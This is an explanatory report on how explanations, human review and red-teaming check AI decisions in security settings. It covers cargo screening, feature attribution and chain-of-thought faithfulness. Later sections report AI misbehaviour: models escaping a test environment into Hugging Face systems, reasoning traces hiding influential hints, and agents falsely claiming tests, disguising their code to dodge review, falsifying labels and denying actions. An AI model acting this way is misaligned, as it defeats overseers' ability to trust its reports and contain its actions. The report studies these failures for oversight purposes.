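# Explanations, human review and red-teaming as checks on AI decisions: what each can and cannot establish

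## What a check on an AI decision is asked to prove

Armed forces, intelligence services, police, border agencies and cyber-defence teams use artificial intelligence to sort, rank and flag far more material than their staff could read. Before they act on the results, or let a system act by itself, they rely on three main checks: the system supplies an explanation of its output, a person reviews the output before it takes effect, and testers attack the system to find its faults (red-teaming).

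The term "security setting" refers to fields like these, where errors can deprive people of life or liberty and adversaries try to cause errors. A check in such a setting has to cope with both high stakes and adversaries. A spam filter has many adversaries but low stakes, while a hospital's diagnostic model has high stakes but few adversaries.

### Systems that recommend and agents that act

Much of the AI in these settings only makes recommendations. One model flags possible targets in drone footage for an officer to review. Another condenses a week of intercepted messages into a draft intelligence report. Border agencies use AI to score travellers and cargo. *Customs and Border Protection (CBP)* (2025), the US agency's slides for the Asia-Pacific forum APEC, describes its use of AI to identify high-risk shipments, spot odd patterns in trade data and direct inspections. Cyber-defence teams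 use models for alert triage, which means sorting network warnings so that analysts see the worst first.

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) listed 238 uses of AI in its 2025 inventory, 86 of them in law enforcement, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). Of those 86, 35 count as "high impact", meaning the output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. One high-impact entry in DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory* is a border tool that searches social media and other open sources for threats, then presents its findings to an officer for manual review. According to the entry, the output is not the sole basis for any action. It could still be the main reason for turning a traveller away.

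An AI agent pursues a task through many steps with little human direction, using tools such as code, browsers or databases. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) describes an agent as a language model connected to external tools, data sources, memory and a planning workflow, and adds that some agents can create sub-agents for parts of a job. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote the document with cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

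Reviewers can check a recommendation before it causes harm, because it has no effect until somebody acts on it. An agent's output may already be the action, such as blocking an account, changing a firewall rule or deleting a file. In a July 2026 notice, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described a test in which OpenAI gave its models a benchmark of cyber capability with the usual safeguards switched off. To obtain the solution, the models exploited an unknown software flaw, left their test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, an online AI library, a method OpenAI had not chosen.

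A system meant only to recommend decisions is effectively making them if an officer approves every recommendation within seconds.

### Why modern models are opaque

Older screening software followed rules that an analyst had written and could read, such as "flag any first-time shipper on this route". A modern model contains no such list. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs fit the examples, and individual numbers do not correspond to reasons a person would recognise. Engineers can print out every number and still not know why a particular cargo manifest scored high. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, concludes that the inner workings of general-purpose models remain poorly understood.

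Agents make this worse. The same instruction can lead to different actions on different days, because the models behave partly at random and the surrounding data change. Long chains of delegation also produce logs that are huge, repetitive and hard to search. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of several agents that jointly approve a payment. If the payment turns out to be wrong, investigators may struggle to establish which component caused the error.

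Some opacity comes from law rather than mathematics. European authorities check air passengers' booking data against databases and risk criteria. Wernick, Medlar and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance*, point out that Finnish law keeps the detailed workings of this software secret. So a passenger there could not learn how the software makes its predictions, even if the police understood it perfectly.

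### The three checks, and when each acts

An explanation is an account of how the system arrived at an output. For a model that scores cargo, it is usually a feature attribution, which scores how much each input, such as the route or the declared weight, moved the output. For a language model, it is often the reasoning trace, the text the model writes while working towards an answer. Explanations arrive with the decision, so a reviewer can use them before the decision takes effect and an investigator can return to them afterwards. Their value depends on faithfulness, which is how closely the explanation matches what produced the decision.

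In human review, also called having a human in the loop, a person examines an AI system's output before anyone acts on it and can stop or change it. European law requires this for passenger screening, where a person must verify every automated match before the police or border guards receive it. A single checkpoint is seldom enough for AI agents, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend several: mandatory approval at decision steps, live monitoring with the power to interrupt, and auditing and reversal afterwards. Reviewers are prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output, or to assume nothing is wrong when it raises no alert, despite evidence to the contrary.

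In red-teaming, people or programs deliberately try to make a system fail, mostly before it is deployed. According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, the name comes from military war games in which American "blue teams" fought enemy "red teams", and cybersecurity borrowed it for simulated break-ins. The term is used more loosely in AI. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) gives a working definition of structured testing to identify flaws, but reports that the field has no consensus on scope, structure or criteria for assessment. Red-teaming only measures, so somebody else has to fix the flaws that testers find.

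"Oversight" usually covers everything people do to watch, correct and answer for an AI system. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) defines it more narrowly, as governance and measures that detect or remedy failures, and uses "control" for operational measures that prevent failures before or during use. Under these definitions, a person who must approve each action exercises control, while red-teaming is oversight. The distinction is useful because an agency can have much of one and little of the other, and rules that demand "human oversight" often don't specify which is required.

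### A cargo screen, in numbers

An invented example shows the difficulty each of these checks faces. A port receives 100,000 consignments, 50 of which hold contraband. A model flags 40 of those 50, along with 1,000 consignments that hold none.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contraband | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Innocent | 1,000 | 98,950 | 99,950 |
| Total | 1,040 | 98,960 | 100,000 |

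The 10 contraband consignments that went through are misses, meaning real problems that the model did not flag. The 1,000 innocent consignments it flagged are false alarms. The base rate is the share of all cases that are real problems before any check, here 50 in 100,000, or 0.05%.

Of the 1,040 flags, 40 are real, or about 3.8%. The share is this low even though the model catches 80% of the contraband and wrongly flags only 1% of the innocent cargo. Because the base rate is low, 1% of the innocent consignments is far more than 80% of the guilty ones. Bayes' rule, which *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) applies to surveillance generally, gives the share of flags that are real as sπ / (sπ + q(1 − π)), where π is the base rate, s the share of real problems that the system flags, and q the share of innocent cases that it flags.

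The formula also shows that a large improvement would have to come from cutting false alarms. If the model caught all 50 contraband consignments and the false alarms stayed the same, the share of real flags would rise only to 4.8%. To make half the flags real without catching any more contraband, the engineers would have to cut false alarms from 1,000 to 40. The share also depends on how common contraband is. If one consignment in twenty held contraband, the same model would be right in about 81% of its flags, so a figure measured on one stream of cargo does not carry over to a stream with a different rate of contraband.

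Whether 3.8% is good enough depends on what officers do with a flag. If they opened 1,040 consignments at random, they would expect to find contraband in about half of one, so the model is an excellent guide to where to look, though a flag would be a terrible ground for an arrest. Overall accuracy doesn't show either point, because the model handles 99% of consignments correctly, while a model that never flagged anything would score 99.95%.

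The same problem arises in real settings. Wernick and colleagues cite an estimate that European passenger screening, even at 99.9% accuracy, would produce 500,000 false positives a year. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that only about 0.01% of daily alerts in one large network-security operation were linked to true attacks. That base rate is a fifth of the one at the invented port. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) applies the same reasoning to courts that try to predict rare violence before trial. It criticizes major validation studies because they typically report how well a tool ranks people by risk but rarely report what share of its "high-risk" flags are right.

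People handle such numbers badly, sometimes even with training. If 1% of women have breast cancer, and a mammogram detects 80% of cancers and clears 90% of healthy women, only about 7% of women with one positive result have cancer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that physicians often give a far higher figure because they mistake the test's detection rate for the chance that a woman who tests positive has cancer.

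We know the right-hand column of the table only because the port is invented. Officers at a real port discover false alarms when they open flagged consignments, but misses pass through unnoticed. If inspectors opened 1,000 unflagged consignments at random, they would have only about a one in ten chance of finding any of the ten misses. At American land borders, officers examine X-ray images of vehicles and refer anomalies for further inspection. The scanners covered 27% of commercial vehicles in fiscal year 2024. One of the border agency's performance standards is to inspect every "high-risk" commercial vehicle. *Border Security* (Benedict, 2026), testimony to Congress for the US Government Accountability Office, said that the agency had never clearly defined "high-risk" and had reported no results against that standard.

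### Five claims

When an official assures the public that an AI system has proper checks, the assurance could mean any of five things:

1. This decision is correct.
2. This is why the system made it.
3. The system rarely fails in ordinary use.
4. An adversary cannot make it fail.
5. A named person is answerable for it.

None of them implies the others. Suppose the port's model flags a container of frozen fish and officers find cocaine inside. The decision was correct, but the model may have reacted to a quirk of one scanner's images that happened to correlate with past seizures. An explanation can also be accurate when the decision is wrong, as when an unusual route and a new shipper did produce the flag but the container holds only bathroom tiles.

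Claims about ordinary use concern rates over many cases, so they can't settle any single case. They also assume that the cases keep coming from the same source. If a smuggler learns that the model never flags a certain kind of refrigerated load, he will hide everything in such loads, and last year's miss rate will no longer apply. Kaur (2026) makes the general point in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that results on test inputs place no limit on failures in the field unless a further assumption links the two.

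Answerability depends more on law and organisation than on any property of the model. An officer can be fully answerable for a decision that was wrong, badly explained and easy to manipulate. Good supervision does not automatically create answerability. Manheim and Homewood state that meeting their conditions for meaningful oversight does not assure accountability.

In practice, people often treat one claim as if it were another. CSET observes that a promise to red-team a model for safety is often taken as an assurance that the model will be safe, when it is a promise to measure something. If Wernick and colleagues are right, the EU's highest court did something similar with passenger screening. It relied on human verification to correct discriminatory matches but did not address the many false positives that arise simply because offenders are rare. Knowing that a person looked at each match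 does not establish how many innocent people remain on the list afterwards, which would have to be counted separately.

### One failure, many passes

The claims also differ in how much evidence they need. To prove that the port's model can miss contraband, testers need only one consignment. If they hide a package in a container and the model clears it, they have proved the claim, provided they tested the version the port uses and recorded the result properly. Later successes do not disprove it. However, the test does not establish how often the model fails, or whether a real smuggler would find the same trick.

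Testers would have to try every possible consignment to prove that no such consignment exists. A manifest with only twenty fields and ten possible entries in each allows 10^20 combinations. At a billion tests a second, trying them all would take more than 3,000 years, even without varying the X-ray image. Language models are harder still to test exhaustively, because their inputs are free text of almost any length and the same input can produce different outputs. Testers therefore sample, and a sample with no failures can lower the plausible failure rate but never to zero. By Kaur's calculation, 520 clean trials are still consistent with a failure rate of 0.57%. Moreover, an adversary does not sample as testers do, and needs only one working method, which can be repeated.

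For some machines, mathematical proof can avoid this problem because it can cover every permitted input at once. Manheim and Homewood give the example of fuel-injector pumps, for which engineers routinely set strict limits and enforce them automatically. The method requires a complete formal description of the system and of every situation in which the limits must hold. We don't have such a description for a port used by smugglers or for an AI agent with a web browser.

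## Explanations that score the inputs to a decision

A customs officer who wants to know why the port's model flagged a container will usually get a feature attribution, which gives each input a number meant to show how much it contributed to the risk score. The declared weight, for example, might get a much lower number than the route or the paperwork. In most systems a separate program calculates these numbers after the model has produced its risk score, so researchers call such explanations post hoc.

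A toy example shows how the main methods work. A consignment arrives by an unusual route with irregular paperwork, and the model gives it a risk score of 0.80. An engineer then reruns the model with an ordinary route, ordinary paperwork, or both.

| Route | Paperwork | Risk score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 0.10 |
| Unusual | Ordinary | 0.30 |
| Ordinary | Irregular | 0.20 |
| Unusual | Irregular | 0.80 |

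Either oddity alone raises the score a little, but both together raise it much more. Suppose officers inspect anything that scores 0.40 or more.

### A simple model around one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) in *Why Should I Trust You?* LIME needs no access to the model's internal workings. It makes thousands of altered copies of the case, each with some inputs switched off, and records the model's score for every copy. It then fits a simple model to those scores, usually a weighted sum of a few inputs, and counts the copies most like the original most heavily. The weights in the sum are the explanation. Formally, LIME picks the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where f is the original model, L measures how badly g reproduces f's outputs around the case, π sets how quickly a copy's importance falls with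 its distance from the case, and Ω penalises g's complexity.

With two inputs there are only four possible copies. If all four count equally, the best weighted sum gives the route 0.40 and the paperwork 0.30. It misses each of the model's real scores by 0.10, because a weighted sum can't reproduce an effect that depends on a combination of inputs. If the analyst excludes the copy with both inputs switched off, because it least resembles the original, the route gets 0.60 and the paperwork 0.50. The model is the same in both calculations, so the results differ only because the analyst defined "near" differently.

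Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that some models are so nonlinear, even close to the case being explained, that no faithful explanation of this form exists. They suggested showing users an estimate of how well the explanation fits the model. LIME also generates its altered copies of the case at random, so two runs on the same case can give different explanations. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warned users not to overlook such uncertainty.

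### Shapley values

Game theorists use Shapley values to divide a joint payoff among the players who earned it. Lundberg and Lee (2017) applied these values to models in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, under the name SHAP. The inputs are treated as the players and the model's score as the payoff.

To calculate them for the container, start from the ordinary consignment and switch on the oddities one at a time. If the route goes first, it raises the score from 0.10 to 0.30, a gain of 0.20. If it goes second, it raises the score from 0.20 to 0.80, a gain of 0.60. The average is 0.40. The paperwork gains 0.10 when it goes first and 0.50 when it goes second, so it gets 0.30. The two scores sum to 0.70, exactly the gap between 0.10 and 0.80. For any number of inputs n, the formula for input i is

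φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S of inputs that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the model's average output when only the inputs in S keep their real values. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee proved that, among explanations that give each input a score and add the scores up, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The scores and the starting value must sum to the model's output. An absent input must score zero. If the model changes so that an input adds at least as much to the output as before, whatever other inputs are present, that input's score must not fall. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) calls Shapley values the de facto standard for tabular data (data in rows and columns).

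The exact calculation needs a value for every subset of inputs, which means about a million values (2^20) for a manifest with twenty fields. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that the problem is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast for every model. Software therefore estimates the values from samples, often assuming that inputs vary independently. Some sampled consignments will be absurd, such as bathroom tiles in a refrigerated container, and the model's outputs for them affect the explanation of a real one.

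### What 0.40 and 0.30 leave out

An officer who sees 0.40 and 0.30 would naturally assume that the route and the paperwork each added their share separately. A second model could work that way, with a score of 0.50 for the route alone, 0.40 for the paperwork alone and 0.80 for both. Its Shapley values are also 0.40 and 0.30. But if the shipper corrects the paperwork, the first model's score drops to 0.30 and the container goes through, while the second model's score drops only to 0.50 and officers still open it.

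The interaction in the first model is worth 0.40 (0.80 − 0.30 − 0.20 + 0.10). The Shapley calculation adds half of this, 0.20, to each input's score, so the interaction can't be seen in the scores. *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (2026) similarly proves that, with three or more inputs, the order in which adding inputs would raise the output fastest can change while every Shapley value stays the same.

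The scores also depend on the baseline, which is the background data that defines what counts as ordinary. If the analyst compares the container with others on the same unusual route, the starting score is 0.30, the route gets 0 and the paperwork gets 0.50. If the analyst compares it with other consignments that have irregular paperwork, the route gets 0.60 and the paperwork gets 0. All of these numbers are correct. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* therefore describes Shapley values as a family of definitions, one for each choice of background data. An officer who doesn't know which background data was used can't interpret the scores.

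The 0.30 measures how the model's score responds to an entry on a form, not a 30% chance that somebody forged the paperwork. A clerk's mistake and a forgery get the same 0.30 if they produce the same entry, and somebody has to call the exporter to tell them apart. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that most of these methods measure association relative to some reference data. They reveal causes only under assumptions that people rarely state and that the data meet even less often.

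Shapley values can mislead about which input matters. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) constructs a model with two inputs that outputs 1 when both inputs are 1. Fixing the first input at 1 guarantees that output, whatever the value of the second. Yet the first input scores 0 and the second scores ½. The first scores 0 because fixing it alone raises the average output from 0.5 to 1, while fixing it after the second lowers the average from 1.5 to 1, and these two effects cancel.

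### Gradient maps and counterfactuals

An X-ray image has thousands of pixels instead of a few named inputs. If the model is a neural network, software can calculate the gradient, which is how much the score would change if each pixel became very slightly brighter, and colour the image accordingly to produce a saliency map. Raw gradients look noisy, so researchers have developed several refinements. SmoothGrad averages the maps of many noisy copies of the image. Grad-CAM uses the network's last image-processing layer and gives a coarser map. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a baseline image, often plain black, to the real one, then multiplies each pixel's total by the difference between its real and baseline values.

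That last step can fail badly on a scan. With a black baseline, the difference is zero for every black pixel. If dense objects show up as black, a solid black package therefore scores zero, however strongly it affected the model's output.

Even an accurate saliency map shows only which parts of an image the model is sensitive to. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) includes one map of a photograph for the label "Siberian husky" and another of the same photograph for "transverse flute", and the two maps look essentially the same.

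A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed the result. The container would have scored 0.30 with ordinary paperwork and 0.20 with an ordinary route, and would have passed in either case. Unlike the Shapley values, these two counterfactuals show that the container was flagged only because both its paperwork and its route were unusual. Counterfactuals are popular in lending because a refused borrower can act on them, but at a port the people most eager to act on them would be smugglers.

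### Flaws that explanations have exposed

These methods have succeeded mostly in finding models that relied on irrelevant cues. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad image classifier. Every wolf in its 20 training photographs stood in front of snow and no husky did, so it learned to label any animal in snow a wolf. They showed ten of its results to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Ten of the students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After the students saw LIME's explanations, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

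Their other example was a classifier with a flaw that nobody had planted. It sorted messages from online discussion groups into "Christianity" and "Atheism", and got 94% right on messages held back from training. LIME showed that it used words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. That word appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. On web pages about religion from other sources, the classifier got only 57.3% right. A version trained without many of these accidental cues got 69.0%, although it had scored lower on the original test. People with no training in machine learning then improved the first classifier by striking irrelevant words from its explanations, in three rounds that took about eleven minutes altogether.

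LIME's exact numbers hardly mattered in either case, because the explanation raised a suspicion that anyone could confirm with new photographs or web pages. An engineer at the port who noticed high scores in the corner where one scanner prints its serial number would have found something worth checking, even if the scores were inaccurate. Inferring that a model is sound from a list with no suspicious entries is much less reliable, because the method may have missed a bad cue or the cue may look reasonable.

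### Testing the methods themselves

Saliency maps are hard to test directly because nobody knows what the correct map for a real network would look like. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested a weaker requirement, that the map should change if the network changes drastically. They replaced the learned weights of trained image networks with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, until no learned weights remained. In a second test, they shuffled the labels in the training data and trained new networks until these had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels.

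Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, because their maps changed. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative signals on the way back through the network, and a hybrid of it with Grad-CAM produced nearly the same maps from random weights as from trained ones. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The signs of its scores changed at once, but the outline of the bird in the test photograph stayed visible after much of the network had become random. An edge detector, which traces outlines without any model or training, made strikingly similar pictures. A neat outline around a package on an X-ray may therefore reflect the package's edges more than anything the model learned.

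*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the test's results depend on the images and the task. Guided Backpropagation passed on images made to contain several objects, only one of which determined the label. A method that fails on one set of images may therefore pass on another, and passing rules out only a crude kind of error.

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, asked how often the methods agree with one another. They applied six of them to four datasets. One held the records of 4,937 defendants whom COMPAS, a commercial tool widely used in American courts, had rated as high or low risk for reoffending. For a neural network with only seven inputs trained on these records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated rankings for multiple defendants. On news text, most pairs put fewer than a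 tenth of the top eleven words in the same position. On photographs, LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely (a rank correlation of 0.90), but Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad were almost unrelated (0.001).

Disagreement alone doesn't prove that either method is wrong. The two methods may be answering different questions, as in the cargo case, which had several correct answers because it contained several questions. But users don't seem to choose a method according to the question they need answered. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had run into disagreement in their work. In 86% of responses to a separate user study, participants either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they had no way of deciding. An agency that can choose its method after a decision is disputed can choose whichever one produces the explanation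 that suits it.

### Limits that better software cannot remove

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that some of these failures are permanent. Their theorem concerns a user who wants to know how the model behaves near a case, for example whether raising an input would raise the model's output. It covers methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its scores sum to the difference between the output and the baseline average. It is linear if, when the model just adds up separate effects, each input's score depends only on that input's effect.

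For any reasonably flexible kind of model, neural networks included, such methods satisfy

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the chance that the user detects a behaviour when the model has it, and specificity is the chance that the user correctly finds it absent. Both are worst-case figures across all models of that kind. A coin toss gives 0.5 for each, so the user has no guarantee of beating a coin. The proof relies on the baseline, which makes a complete and linear score depend partly on what the model does far from the case. One can therefore choose any behaviour near the case and any score, then adjust the model elsewhere until it produces both.

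A worst case might never occur in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. On each of five tabular and three image datasets, they trained ten networks, took 20 examples, and tested whether one could tell from the scores which way to move an input or whether the model was sensitive to it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to chance in almost every case. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular tasks. On images, all the methods were near chance.

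They propose testing the model directly by changing the input many times and recording the output. In their example, about 20,000 queries would reveal whether a model reacts to a ten-pixel watermark, with no false alarms and over 90% sensitivity, provided its output cannot change too abruptly. Narrower questions need far fewer queries, and checking whether the model would have cleared the container with ordinary paperwork takes only one.

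More recent theory extends the problem to other methods. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025), Günther, Szabados and colleagues compare all the models of a given kind that would produce the same output for a case with the subset that would also produce the same explanation. They call the explanation informative if the subset allows fewer patterns of output on other cases than the full set does. Otherwise, the explanation supports no firm conclusion about the model's behaviour beyond what the output already showed.

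By this standard, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, and gradients are uninformative for smooth functions whose slope can change arbitrarily fast. Both become informative when the model is simple enough and the user knows that it is. A counterfactual that is guaranteed to be the nearest is always informative, because every closer case must have the same result as the original. Practical software searches for a nearby case without that guarantee, and its counterfactuals are uninformative for complex models. Collecting more explanations doesn't help, since the negative results hold for any finite number.

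This standard is demanding because it counts only what a user can conclude with certainty. Günther and colleagues leave open whether many explanations could make a conclusion probable. They cover only tabular data and accept that uninformative explanations can still help engineers debug a model. But their results hold even when developers are honest, and dishonest developers can also manipulate such explanations.

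Correlated inputs cause a separate difficulty. Suppose nearly everything on one route comes from one shipper. Two models trained on the same records may be equally accurate even though one relies on the route and the other on the shipper. A ranking that follows each model will then differ between the two, while a ranking that stays the same will be wrong about one of them. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a general proof, checked by the software Lean, that when inputs are correlated, no ranking can be faithful to the model, stable across equally good models, and complete. If an agency retrains its model every month, the official reason for flagging the same container could keep changing while the decision stays the same. *Regional Explanations* (2026) adds that LIME and local Shapley values can credit inputs that have no influence on the output.

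### Models simple enough to read

Rudin proposes replacing opaque models in high-stakes work with models that people can read, instead of trying to explain the opaque ones. She argues that an explanation that matched the model perfectly would be a readable replacement for it, so nobody would need the original. Any other explanation is wrong in some cases. If it matches the model 90% of the time, it is wrong the other 10%, and the user can't tell when. An explanation may also reach the right outputs from the wrong inputs. For instance, a summary of a reoffending model might use race when the model itself uses age and criminal record, which are correlated with race.

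COMPAS is Rudin's main example. It uses more than 130 factors, yet it predicts reoffending no better than a model with three rules about age and past crimes. If clerks mistype 1% of the entries, more than half of the COMPAS forms will contain an error. A judge who could read the model would see that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and could take it into account. Rudin calls the supposed trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth, at least for structured data with meaningful inputs. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1%, and being able to read the results helped the team find errors in the data.

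Later evidence mostly supports this for tabular data. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) compared an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a readable curve for each input, with several opaque models. The explainable model scored 0.843, and the best opaque model the paper names scored 0.844. The explainable model also processed 88,413 people in a tenth of a second, while that opaque model took more than 19 minutes. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) tested models that show how much weight each past example carried in a prediction. Across 55 datasets, their accuracy was within 0.12 percentage points of a comparable opaque version. The readable network in *XNNTab* (2025) equalled XGBoost, a popular opaque method, on two datasets but fell slightly behind on three. *Interpretable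 ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which compared sixteen readable methods on 216 datasets, found that those designed to produce the sparsest models take significantly longer to train, though this seems a minor drawback for a border agency.

An interpretable model may still be hard for its users to understand. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) cites experiments in two areas of public policy in which interpretable models were not necessarily more explainable than black boxes. A model's form doesn't guarantee that it can be explained, either. Günther and colleagues show that SHAP is uninformative even for a model that simply adds up one curve per input, if the curves can be arbitrarily complicated.

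*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) objects to the demand for perfect fidelity. It argues that scientists regularly learn from simplified models, and that an approximate explanation can yield knowledge if researchers state its limits and test it against evidence. This is persuasive for the research Oh has in mind, where an experiment can follow the explanation, and for engineers looking for a snow-like cue. It is much less persuasive for a traveller whom officers turn away at the border before anyone has tested the explanation.

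The remaining objections to readable models are practical. Agencies already own systems that they can't open or rebuild, and they can only explain those post hoc. Vendors profit from keeping models secret, and Rudin expects that only policy will change this. Three rules are also easier to leak than a neural network, and easier for a smuggler to evade. The evidence for readable models is strongest where the inputs already mean something to a person. Rudin argues that engineers can build some readability into image models without losing accuracy, but concedes that readability is much harder to define for images. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that a model with five to ten inputs is unsuitable for text. A port could therefore score its manifests with a model that any officer can read and still depend on an opaque one for its X-rays.

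## What a language model's stated reasoning and internal workings reveal

A model that scores cargo produces a number that separate software has to explain, but a language model can explain itself in plain English. Suppose the port adopts a language model to read a shipper's emails, look up the company's history and recommend whether officers should open a container. Before it answers, it writes a reasoning trace, perhaps several pages comparing the declared weight with earlier shipments. If an officer asks afterwards why it recommended an inspection, it writes a fluent reply.

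A language model generates its reasoning trace before its answer and uses the trace as input when generating the answer, so the trace can influence the decision. If the model is asked to explain the decision afterwards, its reply is a self-report that comes too late to affect the decision, and the model may generate it in much the same way as it would explain a stranger's decision. Neither text is guaranteed to reflect how the model reached the decision, and researchers have no readable record of the whole computation to compare it with. They can, however, introduce one cause themselves and check whether the text mentions it.

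### Planting a hint

In the experiment, researchers ask a model the same multiple-choice question twice. The first time, they ask it plainly and record the answer, say B. The second time, they add a cue that points to a wrong answer, such as a note that a Stanford professor favours C. If the model now answers C, they infer that the cue changed its answer and check whether its reasoning trace acknowledges the cue. The faithfulness rate is the share of these changed answers whose traces acknowledge the cue.

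Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, credits Turpin and colleagues with a test of whether a model's written reasoning mentions what influenced its answer. In 2023 they slanted prompts towards particular answers, for example by attributing an answer to an authority. The models' answers followed the slant, but their written reasoning did not mention it. In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models, which developers train to write long traces before answering. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hints that changed its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a trace's length is not evidence that it includes what influenced the answer.

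Young's own experiment, from March 2026, covered 12 models whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions with and without various hints. In 10,276 runs, a hint in the prompt changed the answer to the hinted option. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether each reasoning trace acknowledged that the answer depended on the hint. It found an acknowledgement in 69.7% of cases overall, with rates ranging from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. Size predicted this rate poorly, since two models with 32 billion parameters scored 56.3% and 81.0%.

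Young also scored the same traces by searching for telltale phrases and using a panel of three other models for the unclear cases.

| Planted hint | Changed answers | Acknowledged, by Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, by phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor favours this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The answer appears in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
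| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| The answer comes from a stolen answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor's row shows how much the results depend on what counts as an acknowledgement. A phrase search counts any trace that mentions the professor, even one that then claims independent grounds for the same answer. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the twelve models under the phrase search and seventh under the judge. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here and 39% in the earlier study, which Young suggests is due to more explicit hints, a looser standard of judging and possible updates to the model. An agency that reads "90% faithful" in a vendor's brochure therefore needs to know which hints and which judge produced the figure.

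The method also makes models look less faithful than they are. Adding any sentence to a prompt can change a model's answer when the options are close, and some of those answers will switch to the hinted option by chance. The hint's content had no effect in those cases, so a trace that omits it isn't unfaithful. This probably matters most for the weakest hints, such as the supposed earlier answer.

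Even so, the use of the stolen answer key appeared in traces far more often than the influence of social pressure, and that difference should worry an agency. If an officer adds to a request that a senior colleague already considers the shipment clean, the trace could easily omit that this remark decided the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found unfaithful reasoning on standard test questions with no hints added. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and supports it with different reasoning each time.

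### What the answer and the later account leave out

Officers who see only the final answer learn even less. In a rougher count based on keywords, Young found that about 87.5% of traces mentioned the hint but only 28.6% of final answers did. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young interprets the gap as suppression, but the prompts told the models to select exactly one answer and didn't ask what had influenced it, which could also explain the gap. Either way, an agency that buys a model through a service that hides the trace loses most of this evidence. Even professional testers can lack access to traces. When Apollo Research tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026, it had to use an older model for comparison because it had no access to the traces of the immediate predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

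Asking the model afterwards helps a little. In OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), researchers asked several models follow-up questions, such as whether they had meaningfully used a hint. They gave the replies to a monitor, another model that looks for signs of a given behaviour. The monitor did better when it could read the new reasoning behind each reply than when it could read only the reply. OpenAI concluded that models are not forthcoming in their answers to users.

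Agents also give false accounts of what they have done. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report for its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, lists examples from the company's own work. In one, the model said it had tested its work end to end when it hadn't. In another, it tried to pass off its own code as a person's to avoid a second review. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Apollo found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. When asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated the false claims or withheld a correction. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had falsely denied an action it had taken.

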